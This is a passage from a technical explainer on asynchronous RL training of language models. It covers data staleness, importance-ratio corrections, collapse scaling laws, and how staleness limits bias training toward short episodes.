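In the case below 1, the trainer empties the queue each time it starts an update. While it works, a fraction ρ of the next batch arrives, and those episodes are one version older when the update is complete. The rest arrive afterwards and lose nothing, so the average is ρ. Above 1, the queue fills to capacity, and the trainer takes the oldest groups first, so a larger queue means staler data. The software drops the oldest groups when the queue overflows. (A rule that drops episodes by staleness instead would favor short ones.)

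The company's simulator matched the formulas. Dong and colleagues then compared the predictions with six real runs that used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics.

| C | B | q | ρ | M | Predicted staleness | Measured staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 240 | 2 | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.34 | 1.26 |
| 240 | 120 | 2 | 0.92 | 1.43 | 3.86 | 3.59 |
| 128 | 128 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.44 | 3.29 | 3.09 |
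| 240 | 120 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.42 | 3.34 | 3.40 |
| 120 | 120 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.42 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| 128 | 128 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.45 | 2.24 | 2.01 |

The largest error is 0.27 of an update. For the fourth and fifth runs, the listed inputs give predictions of 3.70 and 2.09, which are higher than the published predictions, but the error is still about 0.3 or less. Either way, the formulas work well for lags between about 1 and 4. Nobody has reported a similar check for lags of 50, or for agents whose episodes last hours.

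The third and sixth runs differ mainly in queue size. Halving the queue cut the measured staleness by 35%, and an update still took about 142 seconds. The developers therefore recommend a queue that holds a single batch, and slightly too little generation rather than too much.

That advice matters less when episodes are long. If generation is slower than training, the queue adds at most one update of lag regardless of episode length, so nearly all the staleness comes from generation. When Li and colleagues discarded surplus episodes from an overfull pool, the remaining episodes spent less time waiting for the trainer, but the lag from generation did not fall in the same way.

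### Batch size and concurrency

In three further comparisons from the same set of experiments, Dong and colleagues kept 120 episodes running and changed only the batch size.

| Batch size | Predicted staleness | Measured staleness | Time per update | Updates per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.38 | 3.03 | 72 s | 50 |
| 120 | 1.95 | 1.92 | 137 s | 26 |
| 240 | 1.35 | 1.26 | 270 s | 13 |

The system finished episodes at almost the same rate in all three cases, about one every 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A batch four times as large therefore took nearly four times as long to collect, and the model got only about a quarter as many updates per hour. Its data was fresher because fewer updates happened during each episode. Larger batches also make each update more reliable, up to the critical batch size, so learning slows less than the update rate does.

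Changing the number of episodes in progress moves a run along the same trade-off. With a batch of 120 and the same number of GPUs, halving the episodes in progress from 240 to 120 reduced measured staleness from 3.15 to 1.92 but lengthened the time per update from 106 to 137 seconds. Speed fell by less than half because each episode runs faster when it shares the GPUs with fewer others, as with the weight reads in the earlier example.

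### Why the mean length drops out

Neither formula includes mean episode length, which may seem favorable for long tasks. Dong and colleagues tested whether mean length matters by choosing four sets of 64 problems that differed in average length or in the spread of lengths within a group.

| Mean length, tokens | Tail multiplier | Measured staleness |
|---|---|---|
| 7,310 | 1.35 | 1.98 |
| 6,740 | 1.68 | 2.37 |
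| 11,290 | 1.29 | 1.85 |
| 10,380 | 1.68 | 2.22 |

A wider spread within the group made the data staler at both problem lengths, but longer problems did not. Staleness grew slightly less than in proportion to M, as expected when part of the lag comes from the queue.

Longer episodes don't increase the number of updates that happen during each episode, because they slow the updates down by the same factor. Take a system that runs 4,096 episodes at once and uses batches of 1,024. If an episode takes one hour, 4,096 finish every hour, so an update can happen every 15 minutes and the policy changes four times during an episode. If an episode takes eight hours, only 512 finish every hour, so an update happens every two hours and the policy again changes four times. The lag is the same, but a 90-day run has time for only 1,080 updates instead of 8,640.

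The developer can restore the 15-minute interval by running eight times as many episodes at once. That takes 32,768 of them, and the lag rises from 4 to 32. So long episodes cost either updates or freshness. For episodes of equal length, with the queue left out,

number of updates = staleness × run length / episode time

Asynchronous training thus multiplies the synchronous limit by the lag that the developer is willing to accept.

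The cancellation should hold for agents too, although the formulas count tokens. Little's law concerns elapsed time, so it applies equally whether an agent is writing or waiting for a compiler. The tail multiplier must then be a ratio of times instead of token counts. For the Alibaba run described earlier, it is 1.53, a little higher than in most of the mathematics runs.

### Eight-hour episodes and ten-minute updates

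Suppose a developer trains on eight-hour episodes in batches of 1,024 and updates the model every ten minutes, a pace that would be slow for short mathematics problems. Eight hours contain 48 ten-minute intervals. The system has to start and finish 1,024 episodes in each interval, so it always has 48 × 1,024 = 49,152 episodes in progress. If all episodes take the same time, each one enters training 48 updates after it began. With a tail multiplier of 1.4, the average group takes 11.2 hours, and the lag rises to about 67 updates. Time in the queue can add up to one more update.

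The other rows show what the developer gets by accepting slower updates with the same batch size.

| Update interval | Episodes in progress | Staleness, equal lengths | Staleness, M = 1.4 | Updates in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1,024 | 1 | 1.4 | 270 |
| 2 hours | 4,096 | 4 | 5.6 | 1,080 |
| 1 hour | 8,192 | 8 | 11.2 | 2,160 |
| 10 minutes | 49,152 | 48 | 67.2 | 12,960 |

By the per-token average that Li and colleagues use, the lag in the last row is about 24 updates if all episodes are the same length. With the tail it is about 43, because a finished episode's lag keeps growing while it waits for its group. Lags of this size have occurred before, but only for the oldest tokens in a run. Piché and colleagues had 3,072 episodes in progress with batches of 1,024, a ratio of 3, and their oldest tokens were more than 50,000 episodes behind, or about 49 updates. In the eight-hour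 example, tokens at the start of an episode would ordinarily lag by that much.

A large developer could hold this many episodes in memory. If each needs a 2-gigabyte cache, as in the earlier example, the caches take up about 98 terabytes. Roughly 10 to 14 racks of 72 chips would be enough if half of each rack's memory were free for caches. But filling that much of each chip's memory with caches slows every episode, so keeping episodes to eight hours would probably take more racks.

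The environments may be harder to provide. Every coding episode needs at least one container, and when Chen and colleagues tried 960 episodes at once, some containers failed to start and others took an hour. The cause was a limit on their account, and large numbers of containers ran stably once the provider raised it. The eight-hour example needs 51 times as many containers as the 960-episode test, and they must stay up for eight hours or more. Even with far shorter episodes, RollArt's production run had long failures in starting environments in 7 of 60 rounds.

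A developer who can run 49,152 episodes at once could also choose larger batches and less frequent updates. With batches of 8,192, the same system would make an update every 80 minutes, or 1,620 in 90 days. Each update would use eight times as many episodes, and the lag would fall to 6 updates if all episodes were the same length, or 8.4 with the tail of long episodes.

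## How much staleness training tolerates

With eight-hour episodes and an update every ten minutes, the policy changes about 48 to 67 times before an episode enters training. Suppose an agent edited files before reading them in half its attempts when the episode began, and updates since then have reduced this to one attempt in twenty. Half the episodes in an old batch still contain the mistake, so much of the update goes into suppressing something the agent has nearly stopped doing. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the breakdown of training on stale data to tokens like these, which come from below-average episodes and are already much less probable than when the old policy generated them.

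Staleness was a problem before language-model agents existed. While building OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, OpenAI's researchers found that staler game data slowed learning, so they tried to keep the data fresh.

### The importance ratio

The standard correction gives each old episode a weight, the importance ratio:

w = probability of the episode under the current policy ÷ its probability under the policy that produced it

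In the example, episodes with the mistake get a weight of about 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1. With these weights, old episodes give the same gradient on average as fresh ones would.

But the average can hide enormous variance. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so w is the product of one ratio per token, and small differences multiply. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure the damage by the effective sample size,

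ESS = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

If all B episodes in a batch have equal weights, the ESS is B. If one weight is much larger than the rest combined, the ESS is close to 1, and the update is about as noisy as one computed from a single episode.

Suppose each token's ratio averages 1, typically differs from 1 by about 3%, and is independent of the others. For episodes of n tokens, the useful share of a large batch is then about 1 ÷ 1.001ⁿ. If the weights keep moving in one direction, doubling the lag doubles the typical difference to about 6%, and the share falls to 1 ÷ 1.004ⁿ.

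| Episode length, tokens | Useful share of the batch | Useful share at twice the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 5% | below 0.001% |

Real tokens aren't independent, and many are so predictable that their ratios hardly change. Still, an agent that writes 300,000 tokens can't use the full product. Doubling the lag does as much damage here as making the episode four times as long. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound of the same form, in which the mismatch between two policies over a whole episode is at most proportional to the episode's length times the square of the distance between their weights.

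Developers therefore limit the ratios. PipelineRL truncates them at 5, which bounds the influence of any one episode but makes the gradient somewhat wrong on average. Piché and colleagues also found that PipelineRL's effective sample size was close to that of a conventional run with 8 updates per round, although its oldest tokens were much staler. This is a benefit of changing the weights mid-episode.

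Truncating the importance ratios may only delay a collapse. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with a lag of up to 10 updates and truncated the ratios at 8, the setting they had found best for delaying collapse. The effective sample size still shrank until a few episodes dominated each update. The policy then changed abruptly and accuracy fell sharply.

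### What clipping throws away

GRPO avoids the product by using a separate ratio r for each token. With advantage A, a token contributes

the smaller of r × A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

to the quantity that training maximizes. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it, and ε is usually 0.2. If a token in a successful episode had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it and has 0.13 now, its ratio is 1.3. That is above 1.2, so the token drops out of the update, since it has already gained enough. A token in a failed episode drops out once its ratio is below 0.8.

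Token ratios don't grow with episode length, but they correct only for changes in how likely the policy is to choose each token at a given point in an episode. They don't correct for changes in how often the policy reaches that point.

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, tested clipping on very old data. They trained on each batch of mathematics answers only after 256 more model updates. Training with ordinary GRPO still improved the models, but all six ended up between 2.6 and 10.6 percentage points worse than with nearly fresh data.

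On the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, clipping removed 1.22% of tokens when the data was stale, compared with 0.05% when it was fresh. The clipped tokens were few, but most were ones the model had been undecided about, such as "First", "Thus" and "verify", which begin or redirect a line of reasoning. When Zheng and colleagues turned clipping off, the model learned much faster, at times as fast as with fresh data, but later collapsed. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* likewise reports that widening the permitted range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored strong early learning.

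So even data 256 updates old contains plenty to learn from, but the difficulty is keeping a few extreme ratios from ruining the model. Staleness also affects exploration. *BAPO* (2025) found that as lag rose under GRPO, the model's choices lost variety faster, more tokens hit the clipping limits and training became less stable.

### The collapse laws

The effect of a lag of 50 updates depends on the size of those updates, which the learning rate sets. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied both the lag and the learning rate. In its set-up, the machines that generate answers keep the same weights for S updates and then receive the latest ones. The lag therefore repeatedly climbs from 0 to S − 1 and drops back to 0, averaging (S − 1)/2.

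The experiments trained two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. Each update used 8 attempts at each of 256 problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. The experiments tested three values of S and four constant learning rates, with no correction for stale data beyond GRPO's clipping. The table gives the number of updates before training collapsed, meaning that reward dropped abruptly and severely. The results were identical for both models.

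| Learning rate, millionths | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.2 | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 0.1 | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on S times the learning rate. Every run with a product of 1.6 millionths or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 millionths or more collapsed. Further runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32 narrowed the gap, with the model remaining stable for about 1,400 updates at a learning rate of 0.08 millionths, a product of 2.56 millionths. The largest stable learning rate is therefore roughly proportional to 1/S, so doubling the interval between weight transfers roughly halves it.

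Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate. The number of updates before collapse times the learning rate was always 32 millionths, whatever the value of S. A lower learning rate can therefore delay collapse without making a run stable, and Song and colleagues warn against taking a long period of rising reward as proof of safety. The run at S = 32 with a learning rate of 0.1 millionths, for example, initially looked much like its stable neighbors.

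An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, tested only at S = 16, collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at the three higher learning rates. The number of updates before collapse was again inversely proportional to the learning rate, but here the product of the two was 64 millionths. At a learning rate of 0.1 millionths, the model was stable for about 800 updates.

The match in timing is less exact than it looks, because Song and colleagues date each collapse to the first set of transferred weights that shows it. The recorded times are therefore always multiples of S, and at S = 32 they can be off by almost 32 updates. If the constant is the same for every run, the Llama results fit any value between 28.8 and 32 millionths. Most settings also had only one run, although three runs at each learning rate for the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32 collapsed at the same recorded points.

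### Why the product matters

Staleness bias is the difference between the average gradient from old data and the one that fresh data would give. Song and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions,

staleness bias ≤ C × U × k × η

where k is the lag, η is the learning rate, U is the largest distance that the weights can move in one update per unit of learning rate, and C measures how sensitive the gradient is to a change in the policy that generated the data. Two policies k updates apart can differ by at most U × k × η. Over that distance the old policy's choice of episodes changes by a limited amount, and so do the ratios used to weight them. Adding the two effects gives the bound, which returns to zero whenever the generating machines receive new weights.

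To explain why runs collapse, Song and colleagues add a model in which the bias reinforces the policy's latest movement. A limit on the bias's size isn't enough, since the bias could also push the policy back to where it was. In the model, the movement sustains itself when the product of lag and learning rate is above some threshold. The optimizer, AdamW, rescales gradients to keep step sizes fairly constant, so the weights then drift at a steady speed per unit of learning rate. They leave the region where the training objective is reliable once the learning rate summed over steps reaches a fixed total, which would explain when runs collapse.

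Song and colleagues assume this feedback. They can derive it for one simplified part of GRPO on hard problems, where the model succeeds less than half the time. Other parts can oppose it, and they did not measure its direction in their runs.

### A cap for each episode length

The paper doesn't discuss tasks that take hours, so what follows is an inference from its results. If lag × learning rate has a ceiling c, then the learning rates of all the updates made during one episode can add up to no more than c. Over the whole run,

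total learning rate ≤ c × run length / episode time

The update interval has dropped out. A developer can divide the time into finer and finer updates, but each must then be proportionally smaller.

The mean lag is the natural quantity to carry over from the periodic set-up, because Song and colleagues' model depends on it. Their largest stable product of mean lag and learning rate was 1.24 millionths. Applied to the example of eight-hour episodes over 90 days, with equal episode lengths and the same lag for every token, this gives:

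| Update interval | Lag | Largest learning rate, millionths | Updates in 90 days | Total learning rate, millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 | 0.31 | 1,080 | 335 |
| 1 hour | 8 | 0.155 | 2,160 | 335 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 0.026 | 12,960 | 335 |

A synchronous run with 270 updates at a learning rate of one millionth, a common choice in these papers, has a total of 270 millionths. On these figures, the asynchronous run makes 48 times as many updates but can move the weights only about a quarter further. Changing the weights mid-episode would halve the average lag and double the total to 670 millionths. Asynchrony would then allow many more updates but leave the serial limit nearly unchanged.

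The total learning rate doesn't determine how much a run learns. The 12,960 small updates use 48 times as many episodes, so more of their movement is in a useful direction. A synchronous run could get much the same benefit from a larger batch.

The value of c comes from experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, fairly short answers, and a lag that regularly returned to zero, which never happens in a continuously running system. A run by Zheng and colleagues is direct evidence against treating the value as general. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary GRPO at a learning rate of one millionth and a lag of 256. The product of the two, 256 millionths, is 100 times the largest stable product in Song and colleagues' tests. For the first 256 updates all the data came from the original model, so by the timing law the run should have collapsed after about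 32 updates. Instead, its average score fell only from 25.2% to 22.5%.

Zheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which could hide a late collapse, but they describe GRPO as stable at this lag, though less accurate. The two papers used different training problems and several different settings, and it isn't clear which difference matters. The inverse relation between lag and learning rate may well hold within one set-up, but the ceiling can evidently vary by a factor of about 100.

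### Raising the limit

Zheng and colleagues' own method, M2PO, replaces the fixed clipping range with a limit on the average of (log r)² over the whole batch. Among the tokens that ordinary clipping could affect, it removes the most extreme until the average is below 0.04. On the 32-billion-parameter model, this cut the share of removed tokens from 1.22% to 0.06%. The table gives average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks.

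| Model | GRPO, nearly fresh data | GRPO, lag 256 | M2PO, lag 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

M2PO on old data beat GRPO on nearly fresh data for five of the six models. The comparison changes the method as well as the age of the data, so it doesn't show that staleness is harmless, but the loss must be small. If it were equally small for agents, the ten-minute schedule could use an ordinary learning rate, and all 12,960 updates would count in full instead of amounting to about 335.

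M2PO has worked less well in other groups' tests. When Huang and colleagues tried it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a maximum lag of 12, training collapsed, and reducing the lag to 10 didn't reliably help. They suspect that the mixture of lags in their system caused the collapse, since Zheng and colleagues' batches all had nearly the same age. This is worrying because real asynchronous systems also mix lags, although Huang and colleagues ran the test on GPUs known to aggravate small numerical differences between generation and training. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that its method, which bases the correction on the part of the answer already written, beat M2PO by 1.4 points in its staler setting.

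Huang and colleagues' method, VCPO, adjusts the learning rate to the quality of each batch. It multiplies the normal rate by the square root of the ratio of the batch's effective share to that of fresh data. If the ratio falls to a quarter, the learning rate halves. VCPO also chooses the baseline for the rewards to minimize the variance of the weighted gradient. With VCPO, a 7-billion-parameter model remained stable with a lag of up to 128 and matched synchronous training. Using a learning rate ten times lower throughout also made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and reached a lower accuracy.

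A lag of 10 already gave the maximum time savings in those tests. On competition mathematics, VCPO at that lag scored 71.6% after 92.8 GPU-hours, compared with 72.0% after 134.4 GPU-hours for synchronous training. Higher lags are useful only when episodes are long compared with updates, as they are for agents.

Group-mass capping, proposed by He and colleagues, limits the average importance ratio in a group. Their tests set the limit at 1.28. If seven episodes in a group of eight have a ratio of 1 and the eighth has a ratio of 9, the average is 2. The method multiplies all eight ratios by 0.64, so the eighth episode still counts nine times as much as each of the others. This reduces the group's influence on the update but preserves the direction of its gradient, which truncating only the large ratio would change.

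They tested the method in a simulation where longer answers arrived later, as in a real system. After 800 updates, the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Qwen3 model | Mean lag, about | GRPO | VCPO | Group-mass capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 160 | 21.6% | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| 4B | 140 | 28.0% | 33.6% | 56.2% |
| 8B | 140 | 36.1% | 43.6% | 59.6% |

VCPO did much worse here than its developers' results at a lag of 128 would suggest. When Huang and colleagues tested M2PO, it also did much worse than its developers' results would suggest. A method's best published lag is therefore a poor guide to how it will do in someone else's system, where the tuning is different and the batches may be smaller.

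### Whether correction removes the cap

He and colleagues also prove a bound on the average squared gradient, which approaches zero as training converges. If every episode has the same lag and the capping threshold is fixed, the bound is a sum of terms proportional to

1/(ηN), η and (η × lag)⁴

where N is the number of updates. They don't apply it to episode length, but doing so takes only a substitution. Let R be the number of episode lengths that fit into the run, so that N = lag × R, and let x = η × lag be the total learning rate spent during one episode. The terms become

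1/(xR), η and x⁴

Finer updates with the same x shrink only the middle term, which comes from noise. Once that term is small, the guarantee depends only on x and R, and the best choice of x makes it proportional to R^(−4/5). For synchronous training, the guarantee is proportional to R^(−1/2). So asynchrony helps, but beyond a certain point the guarantee improves only by training for more episode lengths, not by making more updates.

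This result supports the idea of a cap on updates per episode length even with a good correction, though a softer one than the collapse laws suggest. It is a worst-case result with unknown constants, and actual training may do better. The constants matter because a cap of several hundred full-sized updates per episode wouldn't limit training on eight-hour tasks.

### Longer episodes and agents

Zheng and colleagues expect lags of up to 120 updates for agents that repair software, but their tests used mathematics and short programming problems, with at most 16,000 tokens of context. The VCPO tests at a lag of 128 used answers of up to 2,048 tokens, and the group-mass capping tests used answers of up to 4,096 tokens.

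Huang and colleagues cut the maximum lag to 2 for mathematics with up to five rounds of tool use and 12,288 tokens, because the episodes were longer and the tool outputs were often unlike anything in the model's earlier training. Training was stable with VCPO but collapsed with truncation alone. VCPO matched the best synchronous accuracy in about 42 hours instead of 105. In the eight-hour example, however, a lag of 2 allows only 540 updates in 90 days.

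The most relevant evidence comes from *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents with up to 128,000 tokens of context and, for software repair, up to 300 turns. Its method records each token's probability when the token is generated, so the ratio of the token's current probability to its original one is correct even if the weights change mid-episode. The update excludes any token whose ratio falls outside a set range, whether its episode went well or badly. Ordinary GRPO keeps a token from a failed episode however large its ratio becomes. The permitted range was 0.7 to 6 for mathematics and 0.2 to 4 for software.

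They also stop using groups. The model attempts each task once, and a second trained model estimates the baseline, as in Proximal Policy Optimization. An episode can then enter training as soon as it is graded, which would reduce the lag in the eight-hour example from 67 to 48 updates.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, while the new method ran stably for about 1,000. Most of the stability came from the filter, since GRPO with the filter was also stable. On a standard test of software repair, the model scored 23.0% before training, 27.0% after GRPO with the filter, and 29.8% after the full method, which also drops groups. The method's developers also used it to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. These runs let the lag vary instead of testing fixed values, so they don't show how much lag training can tolerate.

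Another approach separates the two uses of the old policy in ordinary clipping, which are as the reference for correcting the data and as the center of the range within which the new policy may move. When the data is stale, centering the range on the old policy keeps the model close to where it was dozens of updates ago. PPO-EWMA (Jacob Hilton, Karl Cobbe and John Schulman, 2022) instead centers the range on a moving average of recent weights, and still uses the policy that generated the data for the correction.

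AReaL uses a similar separation, but when Zheng and colleagues tried its version at a lag of 256, training broke down early. Hou and colleagues object that if weights change mid-episode, a system would have to store a long history of old models to compute the exact probabilities, so they dropped the intermediate policy and accepted some bias.

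## Why slow episodes get too little weight

Corrections for stale data can help only with episodes that reach the trainer, and in many systems slow episodes reach it less often than quick ones. Some systems train on whichever episodes finish first. Others discard an episode if the policy has changed too many times since the episode began. These rules save time or keep the data fresh, but if hard tasks take longer than easy ones, the model trains mostly on easy ones. If the best method for a task is slow, the model sees too few examples of that method.

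*Forge*, an account by the Chinese developer MiniMax of its own training system, describes agent episodes that last from seconds to hours. When a system trains on episodes in the order they finish, short and easy tasks dominate early in training and hard ones arrive later in clusters, which makes training unstable.

### How a staleness limit shortens the data

Dong and colleagues used their simulator to compare two rules for discarding surplus episodes. A staleness limit discards any group that is too many updates old. A position rule drops the group that finished longest ago whenever the queue overflows, regardless of staleness. The table shows the test in which episode lengths varied most. In every case, the longest episode generated had 12,080 tokens.

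| Rule | Mean length generated | Mean length trained on | Longest trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, smaller queue | 1,349 | 1,344 | 12,080 |
| Position, larger queue | 1,357 | 1,352 | 12,080 |
| Staleness limit of 4 | 1,351 | 1,077 | 9,572 |
| Staleness limit of 3 | 1,355 | 1,027 | 7,979 |
| Staleness limit of 2 | 1,359 | 962 | 6,388 |
| Staleness limit of 1 | 1,354 | 897 | 5,430 |

Under the strictest limit, the average episode used in training was 34% shorter than the average episode generated, and no episode used in training was more than half as long as the longest one generated. When lengths varied less, the same limit reduced the average length by 12%. The position rule changed the average length by less than half a percent in every test.

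Staleness counts the model updates since an episode started, so a long episode can exceed the limit before it finishes. With a model update every ten minutes and a limit of four updates, a ten-minute episode is one update old when it finishes and can wait through three more. A 50-minute episode is already five updates old when it finishes, so the software discards it at once.

Under the position rule, whether a group is dropped depends only on what happens after it joins the queue. It is dropped if enough newer groups finish before the trainer reaches it. Once the system has been running for a while, neither the arrival of newer groups nor the trainer's progress depends on how long this group took. If the trainer is faster than generation, the queue never overflows and the trainer uses every group. The proof treats finished episodes as independent of those still running, which Dong and colleagues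 say is close enough to true when many different groups run at once.

### Ten minutes or two hours

Suppose a model can solve a problem by a quick method that takes ten minutes or a slow one that takes two hours, and picks each half the time. The system has 130 slots, and each slot starts a new episode as soon as the last one ends. At any moment, about 120 slots are running the slow method and 10 the quick one. In an hour, 60 episodes of each kind finish. If the trainer uses them all, half of the training episodes come from the slow method, although each one takes 12 times as long.

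So a difference in speed isn't enough to cause the bias. It also takes some rule that favors quick episodes:

| How the system collects episodes | Slow episodes in the training data |
|---|---|
| Slots refill freely and the trainer uses everything | 50% |
| Each method has half the slots to itself | 8% |
| The system starts 300 episodes and trains on the first 100 to finish | 0% |
| Updates come every ten minutes, with a staleness limit of 8 | 0% |

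The figure is 8% because each slot finishes 12 quick episodes for every slow one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) analyze this case, in which episodes arrive at a rate inversely proportional to their duration. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write machine-learning programs for 12 competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. On one task, predicting which online requests for a free pizza would succeed, the programs' average running time fell sharply during training. The model settled on a simple linear method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs could score 0.65.

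The bias can produce this result even when the slower program earns the higher reward. Suppose a third of the model's programs crash and score 0, a third use the quick method and score 0.64, and a third use the slow method and score 0.65. Crashes also take ten minutes. Both working methods score above average, so training reinforces both. If the strength of reinforcement is a method's share of the batch times its average advantage, unbiased data reinforces the two almost equally. A batch with 12 quick episodes for every slow one reinforces the quick method almost 12 times as strongly, and the model soon uses it nearly all the time.

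### Weighting by duration

Yang and colleagues correct the bias by multiplying each episode's contribution to the update by

duration ÷ average duration in the batch

In a batch with 12 quick episodes and 1 slow one, the average duration is 18.5 minutes. Each quick episode gets a weight of 0.54 and the slow one gets 6.5. The 12 quick episodes together also have a weight of 6.5, so the two methods count equally again.

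This weighting makes the update noisier because half of it now depends on a few slow episodes. A batch of 130 episodes with 10 slow ones has an effective sample size of only about 37, by the measure used earlier for importance ratios. The correction also has to match how the system collects data. If slots refill freely and the trainer uses every episode, the data has no bias to remove, and the weights would give the slow method 92% of the influence. Weighting also can't help if no slow episodes arrive.

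In the Kaggle experiments, the system started more programs than it needed and trained on the first ones to finish. A program's chance of being included depended on its place in the finishing order, not strictly on the inverse of its duration, so weighting by duration may not have cancelled the bias exactly. The weighting still helped the model find slower and better programs, such as one using gradient boosting that scored 0.67, compared with 0.62 from ordinary training. Across the tasks, the best solutions improved by an average of 3.85%.

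That is a modest gain. Giving programs partial credit for progress improved the best solutions by 22%, so a lack of feedback seems to have been the bigger problem on these tasks. Running times kept falling even with the duration weights, which Yang and colleagues attribute to good programs generally being fast. But these were short jobs (one of the better programs took 115 seconds), and the bias against slow programs could matter more where good solutions take hours.

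### Lag from generating and lag from waiting

Li and colleagues split the average lag of an episode's tokens into two parts:

staleness = updates made during generation + updates made while waiting

The PACE method reduces the waiting by discarding finished episodes when too many are waiting. If the target is 100 waiting episodes and there are 150, PACE aims to reject a third, though it smooths this fraction over time.

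The system then has to choose which episodes to reject. Li and colleagues found signs that rejecting them by total staleness, though simple, removes hard problems. In a test with a fixed model, the problems it solved least often tended to have the stalest episodes. In a training run that rejected episodes this way, rewards late in training were higher than in synchronous training, but accuracy on separate mathematics tests was lower. The rewards had probably risen partly because the remaining problems were easier.

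PACE therefore counts lag from waiting in full but discounts lag from generation if the model would still write much the same thing. When new weights arrive mid-episode, the system measures how much they change the probabilities of the tokens already written, and compares this change with those in other recent episodes. Suppose a long episode has a lag of 10 from generation and 1 from waiting, and a short one has 1 and 4. If episodes are ranked by total staleness, the long one goes first, with 11 to the short one's 5. But if the long episode's probabilities changed less than those of three quarters of recent episodes, PACE counts only about 1% of its generation lag. Its score is then 1.1, while the short episode scores at least 4 and goes first.

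The table gives each run's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, at its best evaluation within 300 updates. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote each answer in a single turn, and a 4-billion-parameter model could run code while answering.

| Method | Single answers | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| M2PO | 38.8% | 39.1% |
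| PACE, ranking by total staleness | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| PACE, discounted generation lag | 41.3% | 47.9% |

An update took 28 seconds with PACE, 2 seconds more than without the filter. On single answers, PACE matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time and reached 18.7% higher accuracy than unfiltered asynchronous training in the same elapsed time.

Discounting the generation lag, the part of the method that protects long episodes, added 2.1 points in both settings. Most of the 18.7-point gain with code came simply from discarding surplus episodes. Some of that gain may come from hardware, since the PACE runs with code used four GPUs to generate episodes and the unfiltered run used two.

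PACE will do less for tasks that take hours if generation is slower than training, because there will be no surplus episodes to reject. The answers in its test were also short, at no more than 8,192 tokens. But the test suggests that a developer who must discard some episodes should not penalize an episode for how long it ran.

### Mixing minute-long and hours-long tasks

Short tasks can push long ones over a staleness limit by making updates more frequent. In the earlier system, with 4,096 episodes in progress and batches of 1,024, eight-hour episodes have a lag of 4. If nine out of ten episodes took ten minutes instead, an update would happen about every 14 minutes. The quick episodes would have a lag below 1, and the eight-hour ones would have a lag of about 34. A limit of 8 would then discard every long episode, even though long episodes take up 84% of the slots. The average lag would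 still be 4, so a developer who watched only the average would miss the problem.

A fixed quota for each kind of task prevents slow episodes from getting too little weight. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on four kinds of agent work, using eight tasks of each kind in every update. Slow kinds got more slots, so tasks that required building a software feature had room for 31 groups at a time, while office-assistant tasks had room for 4. If one kind ran short, the trainer waited for it instead of filling the gap with another. When they gave each batch to a single kind of task in turn, the model began to make mistakes with its tools and the reward collapsed.

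Quotas protect slow kinds of task, but they don't protect slow attempts at tasks of the same kind. The system used by Zhang and colleagues discards all unfinished episodes each time it transfers new weights, which happened every two updates in that run. An attempt at a coding task that runs out of time also loses 20% of its reward, which gives the model an incentive to use quick methods. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more lenient system, where the deadline depends on the task.

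Another remedy is to restrict the order in which episodes enter training. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) uses a rule called windowed FIFO (first in, first out), and *LoongSage* (2026) describes a version of it in a training system from Baidu. In Baidu's version, the trainer can take a finished group only if it started within one batch of the oldest group still outstanding, so quick groups further ahead have to wait. This keeps long tasks in the data, but if every batch contains an eight-hour task, the trainer can't get more than about a batch past an unfinished one. Updates would then come in bursts, with pauses of up to eight hours between them.

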